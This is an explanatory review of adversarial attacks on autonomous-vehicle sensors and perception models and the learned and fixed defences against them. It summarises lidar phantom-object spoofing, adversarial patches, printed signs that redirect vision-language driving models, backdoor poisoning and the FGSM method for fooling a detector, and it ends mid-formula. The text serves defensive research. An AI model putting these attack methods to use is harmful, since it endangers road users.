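# Can AI be the main defence of autonomous vehicle sensors against adversarial attacks?

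## Vehicle sensors, the attacks on them and the kinds of defence

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. The software uses sensor data such as camera images, laser and radar ranges, and satellite positions. A neural network called the perception model identifies objects, lanes and signs in the sensor data, and the software uses the results to make driving decisions. Over the past decade, security researchers have deceived all of these sensors and the perception model, often in laboratories and simulators. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), covers 121 papers on such attacks and the defences against them.

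One proposal is for manufacturers to add more AI, putting a learned model in or beside every sensor and relying on it to catch both known and new attacks. Critics answer that such a model can itself be attacked and is unreliable on data unlike its training data. The disagreement is about whether AI can be the main defence, meaning the one that provides most of the protection, so that its failure leaves the vehicle exposed. The answer depends largely on what each sensor physically measures and where an attack enters the chain from sensor to brakes.

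### What the sensors measure

A camera records light as an image. It is the only sensor that captures colour, lettering and lane paint, but it works poorly in darkness, glare and rain. A stereo camera consists of two cameras side by side and also measures depth, using the shift of an object between the two images. Lidar fires laser pulses in many directions and calculates distance from the time each reflection takes to return. The results form a point cloud, a set of points in three dimensions. Radar uses radio waves and measures velocity as well as distance. It has a longer range than lidar and copes with bad weather, but resolves less detail. Ultrasonic sensors time the echo of a sound pulse and are used for parking and other slow manoeuvres at close range.

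The remaining sensors track the vehicle's own position and motion. A satellite receiver, such as a GPS receiver, computes its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Inertial sensors (accelerometers and gyroscopes) measure the vehicle's acceleration and rotation.

Manufacturers combine these sensors very differently. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar for Tesla, against 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars for Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi system. A defence that compares sensors with one another therefore has far more readings to compare in the Waymo vehicle.

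### From echo to brakes

*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes how Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, uses lidar to detect obstacles such as a car stopped in the lane ahead. The software first discards points that lie off the road, using a map. It then divides the surroundings, out to 60 metres, into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and summarises the points in each cell with eight numbers, such as their greatest height, mean height and count. The perception model uses this grid to estimate the probability that each cell belongs to an obstacle. The software groups cells with a probability above 0.5 into clusters and puts a three-dimensional box around each cluster with high enough confidence.

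Tracking then links the boxes from successive frames into one object with a speed and a direction, and prediction extends its path into the next few seconds. Planning chooses a manoeuvre, such as stopping, yielding or changing lane. Control converts that choice into throttle, steering and brake commands. Localisation runs alongside these steps and estimates where the vehicle is. In many vehicles, both perception and localisation use sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate.

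A false reading must survive every one of these steps to make the vehicle do something wrong, and many do not. A tracker, for instance, can keep following an object that goes undetected for a frame. Some newer designs replace all these steps with a single large model that turns camera images into steering. Zhang and colleagues' survey excludes these designs, so its findings about which step stops which attack do not apply to them.

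### Where an attack enters

The most direct attack on a sensor is to send it a false signal. Every sensor contains a transducer, which turns light, sound, radio waves or motion into an electrical signal, and circuits that amplify, filter and digitise that signal. An attacker who sends the transducer a suitable signal falsifies the measurement before any driving software handles it. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor hardware, separates denial of service, in which noise swamps the measurement, from spoofing, in which a false signal makes the sensor report things that are not there or miss real ones. Counterfeit satellite signals can shift the position that a receiver computes. Inertial sensors need no outside signal to work, but sound near the resonant frequency of their tiny mechanical parts makes those parts vibrate, which the sensor reports as motion.

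Other attackers alter the scene instead of the sensor. Their usual tool is an adversarial patch, a printed or projected pattern that makes a perception model err. It is the physical form of an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a learned model gets it wrong. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) expresses this as a formula, where f is the model, x the original input and g(x) the altered one. The attack succeeds if f(g(x)) ≠ f(x) while the difference between g(x) and x stays below a limit ε, so the content of the scene stays essentially intact.

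In a patch attack, the camera accurately records a real sticker on a real sign and the error arises only in the model, so checking whether the incoming signal is genuine cannot detect the attack. The same is true of signs with misleading text. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports on work by Burbano and colleagues, who placed such a sign in view of driving models that read language. The attack succeeded 81.8% of the time against one of these models, DriveLM. In one scene, the model's output changed from braking to "Turn left" although pedestrians were crossing.

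Altered scenes can also corrupt the measurement itself. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns to make a commercial stereo camera place obstacles up to 20 metres too far away or 12 metres too near. Half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. They attribute the fault to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated, and it affected classical depth algorithms as well as neural networks. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used flat mirrors to redirect lidar beams so that objects appear or vanish. This is spoofing without a transmitter, and it falls between a false signal and an altered scene.

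An attacker may also have corrupted the model long before the drive by slipping altered or mislabelled samples into its training data, which is called data poisoning. Gupta and Passerone describe one form, the backdoor, in which the finished model behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular sticker on a stop sign, and then misclassifies its input. Poisoning generally requires access to the maker's data or training process, which is much harder to get than a printed sticker. Attackers can also put malware in the sensor's own electronics. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) points out that earlier lidar attacks all worked from outside and had to be kept up continuously, and examines malicious code inside the lidar that stays dormant until a signal activates it. A defence running on the same device would struggle to detect this code.

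Rain, dirt, broken parts and training data that has gradually gone out of date can cause many of the same errors as an attack. Gupta and Passerone classify weather as a condition that may strengthen or hide an attack, separate from attacks themselves. Engineers can estimate from driving records how often fog blinds a sensor, but an attacker can choose a place and moment when braking would do the most harm, and repeat whatever worked. A model that works well in fog may therefore still fail against an attacker.

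### The phantom car

Lidar spoofing can make an autonomous vehicle detect a car on an empty road. Cao and colleagues tried this on the Apollo driving software in 2019. A commercial lidar registered their laser pulses as echoes, but only across a strip 8 degrees wide, and Apollo's perception model detected no obstacle in any of the patterns they first tried. They then used optimisation to find an arrangement of false points that the laser could physically produce and that would raise the model's obstacle score at a chosen spot just ahead of the vehicle. With 60 false points, this worked about 75% of the time on 300 frames of lidar data from a drive in Sunnyvale, California.

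In Apollo's simulator, the phantom made a moving vehicle brake from 43 km/h to a standstill within one second. In another run, it kept a waiting vehicle stopped after the light turned green. The simulator has no physics engine, so the simulated vehicle follows the planner's commands exactly, and the team had not tried to aim a laser at a lidar on a moving car. They state that the results do not demonstrate the attack on a real road.

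Sixty points is very few, given that a real car that close returns about 2,000, as Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) note in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. So few can be enough partly because Apollo's grid loses height information, so ordinary reflections from the road surface merge with the false points. One phantom that began with 20 false points became an obstacle of 283. Sun and colleagues also found a more general cause. A real car half hidden behind another returns only a few points, and the models classified equally sparse points as a car anywhere, even directly ahead with nothing in between.

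Zhang and colleagues describe two ways a phantom object detected by the perception model could make the vehicle brake. In the first, the phantom appears a few metres ahead and the planner brakes at once, but current spoofing equipment has trouble creating objects so close, particularly against newer lidars. In the second, the phantom moves at a moderate distance from the vehicle. The tracker assigns it a speed and a heading, the prediction system forecasts that it will cross the vehicle's path, and the planner brakes hard to avoid the predicted collision. Zhang and colleagues think the second is more feasible, provided the attacker can sustain the phantom over many frames.

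### What the attacker knows

A figure such as 75% means little without its threat model, the statement of what the attacker knows, can reach and can change. Cao and colleagues assumed white-box access, in which the attacker knows the perception model's structure and parameters and the processing around it. They argued that a determined attacker could get this information by reverse engineering. With black-box access, the attacker cannot see inside the system and can at most observe its outputs. Grey-box access is in between, and the attacker might know the structure but not the parameters.

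Sun and colleagues tested how much the white-box phantom depended on knowledge of the model. They used the 2019 method to build 20 sets of false points that all fooled a later version of Apollo, but none fooled either of two other perception models. Their own attack needed no knowledge of the model because it imitated the sparse points returned by a half-hidden car. It succeeded about 80% of the time on three different model designs and some 15,000 recorded point clouds, again with 60 false points. Although it used less information, this attack generalised better because it exploited a physical fact that all three designs failed to account for, rather than the parameters of one model.

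An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must get past. A defence that stops earlier attacks may still fail against an attacker who has read the paper describing it, so results under adaptive attack deserve the most weight in judging any claim that a defence protects a vehicle.

### Learned and fixed defences

A learned defence makes decisions using a model fitted to data. A fixed defence relies on physics, cryptography, geometry or hand-written rules. Either kind can be used to prevent, detect or tolerate false sensor readings.

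Prevention happens mostly in hardware. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, describes newer models that fire their pulses at randomised times and give them a fingerprint, so that an attacker cannot easily predict when a false echo must arrive or what it should look like. This makes it much harder to inject a chosen pattern such as a phantom car. However, researchers have found an attack that removes real objects from the data of these newer lidars without needing to synchronise with their pulses. Learned models have little part in prevention because they work on data, and by the time there are data the false light has already reached the detector.

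Fixed checks and learned defences compete directly in detection, and the phantom car attack allows a comparison. Sun and colleagues built a fixed check called CARLO, which looks at the space inside and in front of each box that the perception model reports. If laser beams pass freely through a place where a solid car should be, the car is not there. The check cut the attack's success rate to 5.5%. The researchers also redesigned the perception model to first process the view from the lidar's position, where it is clear which objects block others. This learned defence cut the rate to 2.3% without loss of ordinary accuracy, but learning alone does not explain the improvement. Earlier models that had the same view among their inputs stayed vulnerable because other features dominated, and the redesign came only after people had worked out which physical law the models' outputs violated. Both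 figures come from the designers' own tests, which included adaptive attacks.

After an alarm, the vehicle must also decide whether to ignore what it detected. Ignoring a phantom is harmless, but ignoring a real car because of a false alarm can cause a crash. Researchers are therefore also interested in tolerating attacks, which means keeping a usable estimate while the attack goes on. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used spoofed lidar points to push a vehicle's estimate of its own position off course, then compared that estimate with dead reckoning, the path computed from the inertial sensors alone. The comparison both exposed the attack and limited the drift.

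Tolerance can also be learned. One form of jamming floods the lidar with laser pulses, which turns its point cloud into near-random noise. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) argues that the scene cannot be recovered from such a point cloud. It proposes a neural network that works a stage earlier, on the full waveform of the returning light, and rebuilds the point cloud from that. This is sensor-level AI, a learned defence that runs in or beside one sensor and receives only that sensor's data. The network needs raw signals that a finished point cloud no longer contains, so the lidar has to be built to supply them.

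## The case for AI in every sensor, and the case against

A car-parts supplier, a European research project and several academic surveys have each argued for part of the proposal to put AI in every sensor. Put together, and with the gaps filled in, their argument has five premises:

1. An attack on a sensor leaves traces in that sensor's data.
2. A model can learn to recognise the traces of known attacks.
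3. A model fitted to normal data can also flag attacks that nobody has seen before.
4. The sensor is the right place for such a model, because it holds the raw signal and can act first.
5. Manufacturers can update a model faster than they can change hardware or rules.

The conclusion is that learned models in the sensors should be the main defence.

Premise 1 seems almost self-evident, because an attacker who wants a different output from the perception model has to give it a different input, and the attacker's equipment limits what that input can be. The phantom car, for example, had far fewer points than a real one. However, a trace helps a detector only if it is absent from harmless data, and a half-hidden car can have as few points as the phantom.

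The best reason for premise 2 is that rules are hard to write. Kyrkou, Papachristodoulou and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards Artificial-Intelligence-Based Cybersecurity for Robustifying Automated Driving Systems Against Camera Sensor Attacks* that vehicle data are too diverse for explicitly programmed rules to classify the relevant patterns reliably, but that a neural network can learn them from enough examples. Examples are also easy to generate. The team added noise at chosen strengths to camera images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. At the highest strength, even the best of three networks labelled only about half as many pixels correctly as before the noise was added.

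Premise 3 relies on anomaly detectors, which model normal data and raise an alarm when an input does not fit. One common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. After training on normal images, it should rebuild normal images well and unusual ones badly, so a large difference between input and output suggests an attack, even one that nobody has seen before. *Real time Video Feed Anomaly Detection for Enhanced Security in Autonomous Vehicles* describes a camera detector by Lagraa and colleagues that performed well in ten attack scenarios. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the detector would catch attacks the researchers did not think of.

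The case for premise 4 is that each processing step discards information. For example, the network that rebuilds a jammed lidar's point cloud works only because it receives the raw waveform. A model in the sensor can also act before sensor fusion mixes a false reading with good ones, but it has no access to the other sensors' readings.

Premise 5 is stronger when AI is compared with hardware than when it is compared with hand-written rules. Replacing a lidar means a visit to a workshop, while new software can arrive over a mobile network. But a hand-written rule is also software, and it needs no new training data.

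Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion also requires that learned models stop more attacks than the fixed defences a manufacturer could install instead. This is not obvious, since a fixed check stopped the phantom car attack almost as well as a redesigned model did.

### Bosch's second reading of the sign

Eponymous Pickle's *Bosch Deploys AI to Prevent Attacks on Car Electronics* (2020) summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 13 January 2020 on how the German engineering company Bosch planned to protect road-sign recognition from people who deface signs. Later retellings say that Michael Bolle, then Bosch's chief technology officer, wanted to "double down" on AI. TechHQ's *How Bosch is trying to solve ‘low tech’ autonomous vehicle threats* puts those words in quotation marks, but in the copy of the Journal report that Low (2020) posted on his blog, they are the reporter's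 paraphrase of Bolle, who also said that the company was researching countermeasures.

The countermeasure was to have two separate systems analyse the same sign in different ways, one using deep learning and the other a computer-vision process. A disagreement between them suggests that someone is trying to deceive the vehicle. According to TechHQ, the idea is that such an attack targets one component, such as a trained neural network, so a separate component can check the result.

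Bosch was therefore using AI to defend AI, but only for road signs, and the protection came from comparing two systems. How well this works depends on how differently the two systems fail. Comparing different perception models would have exposed the phantom car computed to fool Apollo's model, but not the later phantom, which imitated a half-hidden car and fooled every model design tested.

### What CARAMEL built and measured

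CARAMEL was an EU-funded project on AI-based cybersecurity for vehicles that ran for 33 months and ended in June 2022. Its members made large claims for it. *Artificial Intelligence-based Cybersecurity for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Guijarro Olivares, Hofmann and colleagues, 2022) concludes that the project's detection engine "can provide system immunization at a level of high caliber". The project's coordinator describes the final demonstration as "robust against a wide range of attacks and levels of severity" in *Making smart vehicles more cybersecure*, an article on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal.

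CARAMEL's centrepiece was an "anti-hacking device", a separate controller that runs learned detectors on data from the vehicle's internal data lines. The device sits outside the sensors and can receive data from several of them, so CARAMEL is not an example of sensor-level AI and gives premise 4 little support. It does support premise 5, because the detectors run in isolated software packages that engineers can replace without reinstalling everything else. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* describes this as a way "to counter novel attacks in a short time". In the project's traffic-sign scenario, the device warns the person on board but does not intervene in driving decisions.

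For the camera, the project first considered an attacker who installs malware in the vehicle to add noise or other defects to the images. Fixed filters can smooth out noise, but Kyrkou, Papachristodoulou and Theocharides (2021) object in *DriveGuard* that the filters leave some of the damage in place and also distort clean images. Their alternative is an autoencoder that rebuilds the damaged image. A detector then compares the rebuilt image with the original. If they differ enough, the perception model receives the rebuilt version, and otherwise it receives the original.

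Kamal, Kyrkou and colleagues report in *A Comprehensive Solution for Securing Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* that this restored the perception model's results to within 5 to 6% of their normal level, even for heavily distorted images. The detector recognised attacks with an accuracy above 97.5% on 1,000 attacked images, half from CARLA and half from Cityscapes, a collection of real street scenes. As described, the test set contained no harmless images. A detector that flagged every image would have scored 100%, so the figure does not show how often the detector raises false alarms.

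The project defended against adversarial examples by placing a learned denoiser in front of the perception model, and added lidar as a second defence in case the denoiser could not remove the adversarial changes. It measured performance by intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The camera system scored 0.76 without an attack. The results below, from Guijarro Olivares and colleagues, are for the strongest version of each attack.

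| Attack method | No defence | Learned denoiser | Denoiser and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (FGSM) | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Projected gradient descent (PGD) | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Momentum iterative method | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Basic iterative method (BIM) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.81 |

The denoiser helped a great deal against three of the attacks and hardly at all against BIM. Even the weakest version of BIM left it at 0.42. BIM and PGD are similar attacks that repeat small steps in the direction that increases the model's error, so partial success against one gives little assurance about the next variant. An adaptive attacker would also account for the denoiser when computing the attack, but the test Kamal and colleagues describe applies the attack to clean images and then the denoiser to the result.

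Lidar made the larger difference. The system projects the objects that lidar detects onto the camera image and calculates how closely the two results match. If the similarity score is 0.6 or lower, it treats the camera as under attack and uses lidar alone. The lidar detector is a neural network, but the system uses a fixed threshold to decide when to ignore the camera. The scheme also assumes that the lidar data is correct, which the phantom car shows it may not be.

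One of the CARAMEL project's more convincing results, a cooperative defence against false satellite positions, relies mostly on geometry and needs no trained model. Nearby vehicles share their reported positions and the distances and angles they measure to one another, and an optimisation method finds the few positions that do not fit the rest. In a simulation of 20 vehicles, Guijarro Olivares and colleagues found that the method's mean square error was 77% lower than that of normal GPS when one vehicle was under attack, and 53% lower when six were.

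### What the surveys recommend

Hassan, Din and Mohmand (2026), in *AI-Driven Intrusion Detection for Vehicular Networks*, make a strong general case for learned detection. They argue that systems based on preset rules and signatures cannot detect zero-day attacks, which are not yet known to defenders, and can raise many false alarms in varied traffic. They present AI as the solution to both problems. However, they study messages within and between vehicles, and a forged message differs from a physical attack such as a sticker on a genuine sign. They also describe attacks that corrupt learned detectors during training or fool them in use.

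*Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) covers attacks on sensors and perception models. The promising directions it lists include more robust training, better testing and verification, and anomaly detection on cloud or edge servers (networked computers close to the vehicle). Running anomaly detection on these servers would put the detector even further from the sensor than CARAMEL did.

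### The case against

Critics begin with the fact that a learned defence is one more model to attack. Kyrkou and colleagues give the formula for FGSM, the simplest method in the table:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the model's error. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel increases the error, and the attack changes every pixel by ε in the direction that increases it. The formula applies whatever the model is for, so an attacker can also use it on a detector with the outputs "normal" and "attacked" to move an attacked image towards "normal". The attacker then has to fool both the detector and the perception model with one image, which is harder, but only tests with adaptive attacks can show how much harder.

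The software around the model needs protection too. Guijarro Olivares and colleagues write that the anti-hacking device needs very frequent updates and that its makers must prevent any tampering with it "at all costs". Their device therefore accepts only digitally signed software and keeps its keys in a security chip, so the learned defence relies on cryptography, a fixed defence, for its own safety. Bosch (2021) similarly argues in marketing slides for its AIShield business that AI models need protection against adversarial threats.

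Another objection is that learned models are unreliable outside their training data. Guijarro Olivares and colleagues themselves note that existing training data for perception are biased towards clear weather, so an attacker could wait for fog. Simpler checks can have the same weakness, though critics sometimes write as if only neural networks had it. One CARAMEL check compares the GPS position with an estimate from other sensors and raises an alarm if they are too far apart. Kamal and colleagues first set the limit at the 95th percentile of distances from attack-free driving, so about one normal reading in 20 would exceed it. They warn that a limit chosen in open country may fail in a city, where GPS is less accurate. Any defence with a threshold tuned on data has this problem, and a neural network has many more tuned values than this check.

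The third worry is that relying too heavily on AI for security may create unwarranted confidence in its robustness. De Vincenzi, Bodei and Matteucci (2026) raise this in *When AI takes the wheel*, which discusses "AI-defined vehicles", in which AI coordinates most functions and continues to learn after the vehicle is sold. They argue that AI may perform worse than expected in practice because the training sample may not represent real roads, the model may have learned a coincidental pattern, or the evaluation may have taken place only in controlled settings. For example, a detector trained on simulated attacks could learn to recognise how the simulator draws shadows.

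This brief warning comes from a conceptual paper and has no experiment behind it, but it fits CARAMEL quite well. The CARAMEL team needed the test-track operator's permission to alter real traffic signs, and planned to study that attack extensively in a simulator. Fixed defences can also create false confidence, but their assumptions are easier to find. Anyone can read the rule that laser beams do not pass through a solid car and look for exceptions, whereas a neural network's assumptions are spread over millions of parameters.

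### Three meanings of "main defence"

Supporters and critics often disagree because "main defence" can mean different things. In the most ambitious sense, it means that AI makes the other defences unnecessary. To confirm this, researchers would have to remove every fixed defence and show that the vehicle withstands adaptive attacks on all its sensors, without so many false alarms that it cannot drive. One practical attack that gets past the learned defences but that a fixed defence stops would refute this claim. CARAMEL's designers did not rely on AI in this sense, since they gave the device signed software and the camera a second layer.

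A much weaker claim is that AI is indispensable, meaning that at least one serious attack would succeed without it. The best candidates for such an attack are adversarial patches and misleading signs, which a check on the incoming signal cannot detect. The claim would fail if fixed checks, such as comparing a sign with a map, stopped those attacks equally well. Several defences could also be indispensable at once, so being indispensable would not by itself make AI the main defence.

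A middle position is that AI provides most of the protection. This can be tested by removing one defence at a time, letting the attacker adapt each time, and counting how many realistic attacks now succeed. If removing the learned defences exposes the vehicle far more than removing the fixed ones, AI is the main defence in this sense. The count must also weight each attack by its likelihood and harm, because a detector that stops a hundred kinds of image noise may matter less than one that stops a single cheap sticker. CARAMEL's camera results are a small version of this test. Under the strongest BIM attack, the learned denoiser alone scored 0.03, and the 0.81 came from discarding the camera's result and using another sensor.

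## Defences trained or proved against known attacks

CARAMEL's denoiser tried to clean each image but left the perception model as vulnerable to attack as before. In adversarial training, developers attack the model throughout its training and correct it whenever an attack succeeds, so that known attacks lose most of their effect. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calls this the most widely studied and benchmarked family of defences against adversarial examples. Other researchers clean the input, or prove that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's output.

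### Adversarial training

Developers start by deciding which changes an attacker may make to an input. Call this set Δ. For images, it usually contains every change δ that shifts no colour value by more than a small amount ε. In the notation of the FGSM formula, adversarial training then solves

min_θ E[ max_{δ∈Δ} J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner max is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that gives the model its largest error J on an image x with correct answer y. E averages this worst error over the training examples. The outer min is the developer's problem of finding the parameters θ that minimise this average.

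Training alternates between attacking the images and adjusting the model's parameters, θ. With θ fixed, an attack such as PGD searches in about ten small steps for the change to each image that most increases the model's error, keeping every colour value within ε of the original. The training software then adjusts θ to lower the error on the attacked images. The correct labels don't change, so a stop sign covered in adversarial noise is still labelled a stop sign. Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so with ten attack steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

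The search does not always find the worst change, and training with a weak search gives weak protection. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares training methods on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes. At the largest of four noise sizes (ε), a network trained with ten-step PGD classified 4.13% of attacked images correctly, while one trained with a faster, single-step method scored 0.00%. Even the ten-step network did poorly at large ε. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, its score fell from 46.95% at the smallest noise size to 11.48% at the largest.

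Training for too long can also undo the gain. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a network's accuracy on attacked test images jumped after the 100th pass through the training data, when the training software first made smaller adjustments to the network, and then fell as training went on. Researchers call this robust overfitting, in which the network keeps improving on attacked training images but not on attacked images it hasn't seen.

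### The best scores so far

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, rank defended image classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of images a model still gets right under the strongest attack tried. Their standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, and they lower a model's score if someone finds a better one. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker shift each value by eight steps, which is hard to see. These are the most robust models on the three main collections of photographs:

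| Photographs | Largest change per colour value | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Ordinary models score 0.00% under the same attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so adversarial training has a large effect. But progress has been slow. The best CIFAR-10 score was 59.53% in 2019 and rose by 14 points over five years, and Bunzel notes that the newest model in the ranking dates from 2024. The best model still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images, although CIFAR-10 has only ten classes.

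Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on normal images, but the table does not show this. The ImageNet model's 78.62% is higher than the 76.52% of the ordinary network in the same ranking, but that network is old and fairly small. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary models of the same or similar design and found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the matches are approximate, because nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary model with exactly the same design.

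Robust models lose some accuracy on ordinary images, so whether they are worth using depends on how often attacks happen. The robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison average 46.7% accuracy under attack, where an ordinary model scores zero. They lose 8.5 points on unaltered images, so they make fewer errors in total only if attackers alter more than about 15% of all images. No vehicle is likely to meet attacks that often. However, this calculation counts all errors equally, while attackers choose the most harmful ones. A manufacturer could therefore reasonably accept some extra everyday errors if later processing catches most of them.

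Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate in fog. In a demonstration on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, Croce and colleagues found that an ordinary model classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. They add that adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image damage, so fog is an exception, but it is one that cars are likely to encounter.

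All these figures come from classifying photographs, as does much of the evidence on defences. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, reviewed 237 papers, 115 of them on defences. Only 33 of those 115 are specific to autonomous systems, and the other 82 are from general computer vision.

### Detectors for cameras and lidar

An object detector has to find an unknown number of objects, draw a box around each and label it. An attacker can therefore make an object vanish, create a false one or change a label. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) write in *LipSSD* that adversarial training for detectors usually depends on one attack goal, one noise limit and one measure of error, so the protection may carry over less well to other attacks.

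Their own approach limits how strongly the detector can react to any change. A network g is L-Lipschitz if

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖

for every input x and change δ, where the double bars measure total size. If L is 1, the output can never move further than the input did. The limits of successive layers multiply, so a network whose layers all have a limit of 1 has a limit of 1 overall. Lébé and colleagues rebuilt most of SSD, a widely used detector, from such layers. One training setting controls the balance, since a higher value gives better accuracy on normal images and a lower one gives more robustness.

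They measured results in mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more real objects and falls as it reports more false ones. On Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, the adversarially trained version of their detector scored up to 15 points higher than an adversarially trained ordinary SSD against attacks not used to train either one. They also report better robustness on KITTI, a collection of real driving recordings, with little loss on normal images.

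Those unfamiliar attacks had new goals but obeyed the same kind of limit on total size, so the 15 points are weak evidence about stickers. The method also has no proof, because the part of the network that places the boxes is not bounded. It does not yet extend to detectors built on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, because nobody knows how to bound a transformer's central operation well.

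For lidar, the set of allowed changes is harder to choose. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026) offers a toolkit for testing lidar models that includes several such sets. One attack shifts every point by at most ε, another deletes the points that matter most to the model, and a third adds new points. The phantom car consisted entirely of added points, so training against small shifts would not have prepared a model for it. The toolkit limits added points using a measure of distance between point clouds, whereas the phantom car was limited by what a laser could inject. A developer who trained against the toolkit's attacks would therefore spend effort on some patterns that no laser can produce.

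Published results for lidar mostly report weaknesses. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds leading detectors fragile against coordinated changes to the point cloud, even for objects near the vehicle. Models trained on the detailed point clouds in Waymo's public data were also highly sensitive, so better lidar alone would not solve the problem. The study recommends including adversarial examples when training future models. Kim and Kaur (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, observe that point clouds are harder to attack than images, but that existing defences "often fall short".

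Models that turn camera images directly into driving decisions can use the same training formula, with J measuring the error in the planned path. Some are built on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and general-purpose vision-language models are easy to fool. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used plain PGD to compute attacks on public image encoders, the networks that turn a picture into numbers for a language model. In hundreds of attempts to disguise identities or evade content filters, the altered images fooled six commercial models 22 to 100% of the time.

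Some defences train only the encoder against attacks, so that every model built on it is also protected. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes two such methods, TeCoA and Robust CLIP, both from general image research. In a vehicle, they could help against faint noise but would not help against printed signs with misleading text, because the encoder reads those signs correctly.

### Cleaning the input

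Defences against adversarial patches often look for the patch and cover it before the perception model receives the image. Some search for a small region with an unusually strong influence on the model's output. Others use a second network, trained on attacked images, to mark the pixels that belong to a patch. Neither method requires retraining the perception model, which suits a manufacturer whose detector is already in use.

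In digital tests, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) added patches to people in INRIA, a collection of pedestrian photographs. The patches cut the mean average precision (mAP) of an undefended detector, YOLOv9, to 6.95%, and the boxes around the people disappeared. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists a score of 92.2% on the same collection for Adversarial Pixel Masking, a defence in which a small network covers suspicious pixels. The two figures come from different attacks and detectors, so the difference between them does not measure the defence's effect, but they suggest that covering a patch can restore most detections when the masking network has learned that type of patch.

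A masking network can also make mistakes on images that contain no attack. Adversarial patches tend to be colourful and busy, but so are advertisements, road-work signs and some children's jackets. If the network masks a child wearing a patterned jacket, it hides a pedestrian from the vehicle. The false alarm rate therefore matters as much as the score under attack.

Diffusion purification cleans the whole camera image. It uses a diffusion model, a type of network also used in image generators, which learns to remove random noise from pictures. The defence first adds enough noise to hide the attacker's changes, and the model then removes the noise step by step. The result should look like a normal image of the same scene.

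How well this defence works depends on how much noise it adds. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, an adversarial change of 8/255 is about 0.03, so noise with a typical size of 0.1 is about three times as large and hides it. A patch can change colour values by up to 1, ten times the noise, so the diffusion model would restore it along with the rest of the scene. More noise would hide the patch, but also lane paint and distant pedestrians. Cleaning each image also takes many passes through a large network, and Lopez Pellicer and colleagues list real-time operation as one of four criteria for a usable defence.

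In driving, CARAMEL's denoiser does the same job as diffusion purification, though it is not a diffusion model. It helped a great deal against PGD and hardly at all against BIM. Diffusion purification is not in the RobustBench ranking because Croce and colleagues accept only defences that work without randomness. They explain that defences outside their rules often make attacks harder to compute without making the model much more robust, and adaptive attacks have indeed broken several cleaning methods.

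### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output. Randomised smoothing gives such a proof for an image classifier of any design. The software makes many copies of an image x, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If a share p of the copies, more than half, gets that answer, then no change smaller than

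R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

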